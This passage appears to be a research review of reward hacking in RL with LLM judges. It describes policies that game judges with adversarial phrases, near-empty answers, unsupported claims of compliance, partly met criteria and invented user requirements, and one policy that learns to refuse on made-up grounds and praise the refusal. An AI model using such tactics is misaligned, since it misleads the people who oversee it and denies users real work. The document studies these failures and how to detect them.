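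Judges switched their preference to the rewritten response in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but only 9% of ratings. Across all judges and styles, the rates ranged from 25.5% to 42.5% for comparisons and from 7% to 12% for ratings. Another test used three formatting instructions that a program could check. When a response broke one or two of them but sounded assertive, the larger judges became much less accurate in comparisons but stayed about as accurate in ratings. In a ranking of six models, rewriting the answers of the bottom three moved those models up sharply under pairwise comparisons and less under ratings.

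Ties probably explain part of the ratings' stability. On pairs of equal quality, the judges gave identical ratings 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Expected scores rarely tie exactly unless the researchers round them or the judge puts nearly all its probability on one number. Many rewritten responses may therefore have received slightly higher expected scores without a change in the recorded rating. A count of flipped preferences would miss those gains, but GRPO would reinforce them if the reward were an unrounded expected score.

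In an earlier study, *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) found the opposite pattern under deliberate attack. They looked for short phrases that improve a judge's assessment of any text containing them. They developed the phrases against FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model, using expected scores from 1 to 5 and comparison probabilities averaged over both orders. One phrase raised the average rating of summaries from 3.73 to 4.74, and nearly every summary containing it ranked first among the 16 for its article. The phrases developed for comparisons raised the average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%.

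FlanT5-xl's ratings of dialogue responses were easier to manipulate than its comparisons, even though the two had similar correlations with human scores (0.36 and 0.39). A phrase raised the average rating from 2.93 to 4.63, but the chance of winning comparisons rose only to 54%. For summaries, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.25, compared with 0.55 for comparisons, which might have made those ratings easier to manipulate. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase can inflate a rating by confusing the judge about one text, whereas a phrase that wins comparisons has to work against every text it is compared with. Some of the phrases that raised FlanT5-xl's ratings also worked on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, more reliably for dialogue than for summaries.

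Tripathi and colleagues used fluent rewrites and counted changed decisions, so a shift from 48% to 52% counted as much as one from 5% to 95%. Raina and colleagues optimized their phrases against the judge's probabilities and measured the average size of the shift, so a move from 48% to 52% counted for little. A pairwise verdict can therefore be easy to flip even when its probability is hard to change by much.

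Reinforcement learning partly resembles both tests. The policy starts with ordinary variation in style, and thousands of updates then select for whatever the judge overrates. If the reward is a win rate, the policy can raise it just by tipping close comparisons in its favor.

### Near-empty answers

Some exploits don't depend on a borderline case. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found one when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer and wrote Yes or No, for a reward of 1 or 0. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the judge kept accepting generic opening lines with no solution after them.

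The researchers then gave several judges ten responses with almost no content. On the multi-subject questions that Su and colleagues had used for training, Qwen2.5-72B accepted these responses 51% of the time on average, and the most successful one 71% of the time. The figures were 10% and 29% for GPT-4o, and 0.7% and 4% for Claude 4. Qwen2.5-72B accepted answers from the policies that Su and colleagues trained on at most 35% of such questions. The two studies' prompts may differ, but a near-empty answer could apparently be accepted about twice as often as a genuine attempt.

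Reading the judge's probabilities would help only if the judge were unsure. Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting over repeated judgments was not a reliable defence. Voting removes a false Yes when No is the more likely verdict, so many of the wrongly accepted answers probably had a P(Yes) above one half. Asking the judge to reason first didn't reliably help either, but removing the question from its prompt helped substantially.

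Zhao and colleagues' main remedy was to retrain the judge. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments No, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The 7B judge trained on this data accepted none of the near-empty responses on the multi-subject questions. It still agreed closely with human verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.90. A 32B version still accepted some near-empty responses about 5% of the time on another set of questions. The study covered only empty openings, and misleading text at the end of a response was left to future work.

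### Half-met criteria and empty claims

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives the most detailed record of how policies exploit binary verdicts. Its judges wrote an explanation and then true or false for every criterion in one call, and the reward was the weighted sum of the written verdicts. Every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check them. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share that all three rejected:

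$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the judge has newly credited it, and $J$ is 1 if all three models reject it. The table also shows how often each judge gave false credit before training, as a share of all its verdicts.

| Judge supplying the reward | Subject | False credit before training | Exploitation rate during training |
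|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising after the three models' own scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

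Among 53,447 false credits, 36% were for criteria with several parts, only some of which the response met. Another 35% credited content that the response never stated, and 29% accepted something related but imprecise. The partly met criteria are consistent with threshold crossing, because the responses got full credit for partial work. But the mix of errors barely changed during training and was almost the same for both judges, so the policies mostly led the judges to make more of the kinds of errors they already made. No run used a graded verdict, which might have given those responses partial credit.

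A response can also earn credit just by claiming to meet the criteria. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The judge wrote true or false for each criterion without an explanation, and the reward was again a weighted sum. One policy had first learned to imitate complete answers from a larger model that could see the rubric. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75% of its responses for claims of correctness or compliance. One response got full marks for announcing a derivation that it never gave. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for such claims, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

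A second policy was first trained on the larger model's token probabilities for the policy's own partial answers. The search flagged 1.7% of its responses, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. Both policies had the same judge, answer format and readout, so the difference came from how their training began. Comparing the amount of hacking in separate studies is therefore a poor way to rank formats.

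In the exploited run, all eight responses got full credit in 41.2% of groups. In those groups, binary verdicts don't reward stronger claims more than weaker ones. A logit difference would still rank the responses, and it might reward the most emphatic claims.

The rule that combines the verdicts can also be exploited. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used the usual weighted sum of binary verdicts as the reward. Training raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria held out from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met recovered a third of the loss. Judging the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40%, although this changed the judge's task as well as the formula. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of the loss.

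In the same paper, the researchers measured what the reward encourages by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the criteria had to be met in groups, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

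### Expected scores and win rates

Graded scores didn't prevent hacking either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 judges on ratings from 0 to 9 by gpt-oss-120b. It then trained policies with each judge's expected score as the reward and had gpt-oss-120b grade them. When the judges scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but all showed severe reward hacking according to gpt-oss-120b's ratings. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters only delayed the hacking. Neither a penalty for drifting from the starting model nor rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b prevented it.

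Policies trained with a judge that reasoned before rating got high scores from gpt-oss-120b. But about 100 responses from one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, showed that it had learned to fool gpt-oss-120b as well. It consistently refused the request on invented grounds and then praised its own refusal. This strategy also won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

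A judge's accuracy on fixed responses did not predict how well it would resist exploitation by a policy trained with it. A 14B judge with rubrics but no reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 8B reasoning judge did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.897 versus 0.893), but policies trained with the 14B judge still scored badly when gpt-oss-120b graded them.

Reasoning may also have left less room for small increases in reward, since it often narrows a judge's score distribution. Liu and colleagues don't report the score distributions, so this explanation remains untested. It can't be the whole explanation, because policies also exploited reasoning judges that had not learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

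The researchers repeated the experiment with 8B judges that chose the better of two responses, using win rates within each group as the reward. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge again showed severe reward hacking. The policy trained with the reasoning judge learned to add invented requirements to the user's request and meet them, a trick that works mainly in comparisons because it makes the other response look deficient. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine. This policy scored 86.2% on the hard prompts in Arena-Hard, compared with 39.1% for the policy trained on a 4B reasoning judge's ratings. Arena-Hard also compares responses, so the higher score is consistent with a bias in comparative judging, although the difference in judge size may have contributed.

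Win rates within a group also make hacking harder to notice, because their average stays near one half however much the policy changes. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked progress against fixed responses from GPT-4o.

*Uniworld-V2* trained image-editing models on expected scores from 0 to 5, which the judge gave without reasoning. The variance of the rewards collapsed early in training with judges of 3 and 7 billion parameters, but stayed high with a 32B judge. The policy trained with the 3B judge produced edits that strayed from the source image. The paper describes both smaller judges as prone to reward hacking, but says the 7B judge eased the problem, and the policy trained with it still beat the starting model on GEdit-Bench. Low variance doesn't prove hacking, since it can also mean that nearly every edit is good. But the collapse suggests that graded scores, like binary verdicts,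 can become too similar to guide training.

Wang, Li and colleagues come closest to testing small steps. Their image generators drifted less towards dark pictures when rewarded with win rates than when rewarded with the scores used to compute them. Those scores came from a separately trained reward model, and the evidence of hacking was visual.

### How to measure the readout's effect

A training experiment that varies only the readout could also track the gap between the judge's assessment and the truth. For tasks with an answer key, the gap is the mean P(Yes) minus the share of correct responses. If P(Yes) rises from 0.40 to 0.90 while accuracy rises only from 0.35 to 0.45, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.45, which is a warning that the policy may be exploiting the judge. The gap in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* is steady, so it gives no such warning. Rewards based on the logit difference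 need to be converted back to P(Yes) before computing the gap, so that the gaps are in the same units.

Measuring reward hacking on open-ended tasks requires a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades responses to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps, using both the training judge and a stronger model from another family. It records the gap between their scores, as well as the *overclaim fraction*, which is the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger one rejects. It also tracks the training reward, because a method that only slows training can appear to reduce hacking. Readouts can affect training speed too, by producing updates of different sizes, so it is fairer to compare policies at the same mean P(Yes) than after the same number of steps.

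The three routes should also produce different patterns. Threshold crossing would produce many responses with a P(Yes) just above 0.5. Small steps would keep raising P(Yes) or the logit difference while true quality stayed flat. Comparison bias would raise the win rate against fixed opponents without improving the ratings or true quality of the same responses.

Planting a known bias in the judge would make these traces easier to find. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training environment that does this, so that researchers can see when a policy starts to exploit the bias. Repeating this with the same bias under several readouts would show which readout leads a policy to exploit it soonest.

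Another option is to log a second score that the policy never trains on. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) assesses each response in two ways, uses both assessments to estimate how reliable the reward is, and weakens the update when reliability is low. In an experiment on what it calls token-interface exploitation, this suppressed runaway growth in the reward from the training interface, while the reward from a standard version improved.

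*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also proposes a check that needs no second judge. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are without the rubric in the prompt. The gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three reference models' score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward was still rising at or near the end of the run, long after that peak.
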